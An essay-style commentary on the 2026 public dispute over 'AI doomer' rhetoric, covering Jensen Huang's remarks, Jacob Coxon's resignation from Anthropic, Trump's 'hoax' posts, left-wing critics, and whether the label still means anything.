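Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told Axios in July 2026 that it was "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity, and equally nonsense that it would destroy half of American jobs. He thought scaring workers and companies away from using AI was more dangerous. He also wanted policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and said that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

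Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) describes Huang's remarks as railing against "AI doomerism", but none of the remarks it quotes includes that word. Huang's own phrase was "science fiction". He didn't name the companies he had in mind, but the obvious candidates were Anthropic and OpenAI, both large customers of his company, Nvidia.

Huang has an interest of his own, since AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down. Neither that nor Anthropic's interest in regulation settles whether Huang or Dario Amodei is right about extinction.

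OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was milder, saying that AI companies needed to do a much better job of explaining why the technology would be "really good" for people and their families. Gizmodo took this to mean that doomers hadn't heard a good enough sales pitch, and found it hard to take seriously from OpenAI. In 2015 Sam Altman had said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime.

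### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had done research there and at OpenAI for about three years, and he wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million views when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint.

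Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's argument was better timed than earlier ones, but doubts that it was a better argument. By September many Americans were already angry about data centres, and 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices. He also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief seeming more plausible as people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views don't show that Coxon was right.

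Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS that this was largely why the warning got wide attention. Sceptics pointed out how briefly Coxon had worked there. The Next Web gives roughly four months, while Tenbarge (2026) says in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that it was about six weeks or "at most a few months".

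Senior people backed him. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned the day before that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. In Congress, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

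Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". The phrase is gentler than "doomer", because a person can get into and out of a doom loop. Michael wasn't a neutral judge of Anthropic, since the Pentagon was in court with the company over safeguards on military use of its models. He said the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere.

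Sacks, who had by then moved to a presidential advisory council on science, wrote that Anthropic must pause its planned stock market listing until someone had investigated "the claims of the whistleblower", in The Next Web's paraphrase. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that by 16 September he was suggesting that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". He had first treated Coxon as someone exposing Anthropic and now treated Coxon as someone following a plan, though an investigation could in principle look into both possibilities.

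### Trump's "hoax"

On 11 September, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction. The next day, Amodei called for a slowdown. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to work on alignment (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also called for slowing down.

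Around then CNN ran the headline "AI and the end of humanity? OK, 'doomer' says one Trump official". Searches didn't find CNN's own page, so the headline is taken from SUGATA AI's *AI and the end of humanity?*, which reads like a machine-written summary and doesn't name the official. It describes a Trump official "adopting the mantle of the 'doomer'" and echoing Amodei. That is almost certainly backwards, because "OK, doomer" is a put-down and the official was presumably mocking the warnings.

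On 13 September Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" but accepted that AI needed some regulation, as PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported. The next day, on his site Truth Social, he called the panic a "sick conspiracy" and himself the "Hoax Buster", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He then phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

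Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump grouped AI doomerism with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. The headline uses the phrase "war on AI doomers", but the posts and remarks Basu quotes use the words "hoax" and "conspiracy". These are stronger charges than "doomer", because a doomer in the older senses can be sincerely mistaken, while a hoax requires someone who knows the story is false.

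Trump also asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. Huang had already suggested that they expected the rules to help them. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts instead called the alarm a "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. It isn't clear that Trump's allies agreed on what the alleged conspirators wanted. Not everyone in the administration shared Trump's view. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) described a split over whether to rein AI in.

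Later that month, a memo about effective altruism by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The memo says the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals. It names Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the network, although both have distanced themselves from the movement. It also brings up abortion and veganism, without directly tying either to Amodei.

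### Critics on the left

Some people on the left disagreed with how both the chief executives and the president described AI. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argued that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. She thought it was a waste of time to ask whether the executives believed their warnings, because talk of extinction was "highly convenient" for them either way.

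Lennard still found the timing "suspicious", since the warnings came just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines. But the executives were asking for regulation, which would be an odd way to distract people from it, and she notes that AI shares had fallen amid the warnings. Her argument is stronger without the suspicion, because Congress has limited time, and hearings about extinction could use up hours that might have gone to polluted water near a data centre, even if every witness were sincere.

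Kat Tenbarge, who writes a feminist newsletter, treated "AI doomerism" as a familiar way for the industry to build hype and influence regulation. Her subtitle described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Sacks had also blamed billionaires, but he meant donors who wanted AI restricted rather than the companies selling it. The computer scientist Cal Newport had named the companies' habit "doom trolling" in June, and he urges them to stop it in Amanpour and Company's interview *Doom Trolling* (2026).

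Futrelle, in The Nation, rejected only the president's half of the story. He took the warnings seriously, compared that summer's hacking incidents to cockroaches, because where there is one there are usually more, and called the people who dismissed the warnings "AI risk deniers". Like "doomer", the phrase lumps together people with different views. Gary Marcus, for example, told Business Insider that week that he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans, but that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks.

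### Who is left to call a doomer

By September 2026, people with little else in common were voicing fears of an AI catastrophe. Lennard noted that Altman, Amodei and Musk had all said AI could pose an existential risk. A former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, according to Lichtenberg. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction, the figure Ruth gives, seemed a reasonable enough estimate. Someone who gives that figure thinks humanity will probably survive, but still counts as a "doomer" in the mild sense of the word.

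If the heads of several leading laboratories and politicians from both American parties take the danger seriously, it is reasonable to conclude that the word is no longer useful. People had also stretched its meaning in other ways. *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Lowe Doescher, 2026) has the alternative headline "Doomers worry AI is too powerful" above a summary about laboratory heads and the Democrats who followed them. A reader who knew the word from Sacks's August 2025 post would have expected the summary to be about people who predicted a sudden takeoff.

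Yet people don't seem to use "doomer" for worried members of the public. In Sacks's theory, the public are victims of the doomers, frightened by their propaganda. In this usage, a doomer is someone accused of spreading the fear, whatever that person believes. Speakers also apply the label selectively. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had called for a slowdown too, but Trump's allies made Amodei the face of doomerism. Curi and Caputo's sources said he was an easy target because of both his politics and his focus on safety.

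The word may now apply only to people who want AI development stopped. September's arguments showed that such a group exists. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, and the employees who signed an open letter in July wanted tools to "deliberately pace" the work. Sanders wanted a pause, and another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would halt advanced development until safety rules were in place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would go further. Using "doomer" only for those who want a halt would at least separate Yudkowsky from Amodei, and a reporter could check whether the label fit someone by asking what law they supported.

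Few people in 2026 used "doomer" to mean someone who wants a ban, or Amodei couldn't have been the face of doomerism. That definition would also include people who want a halt because of jobs or electricity bills and never think about extinction. It would exclude anyone who puts the risk of extinction at 90% but thinks a ban would be unenforceable. Critics can already call supporters of a ban "people who want a ban", a description most of them would accept.
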